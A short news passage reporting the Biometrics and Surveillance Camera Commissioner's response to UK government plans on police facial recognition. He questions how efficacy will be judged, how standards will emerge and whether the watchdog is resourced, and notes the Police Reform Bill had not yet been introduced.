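William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies in England and Wales, welcomed the plans but found them short on detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each application works, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. He had also seen forces run live deployments in different ways. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put before Parliament the Police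 Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.
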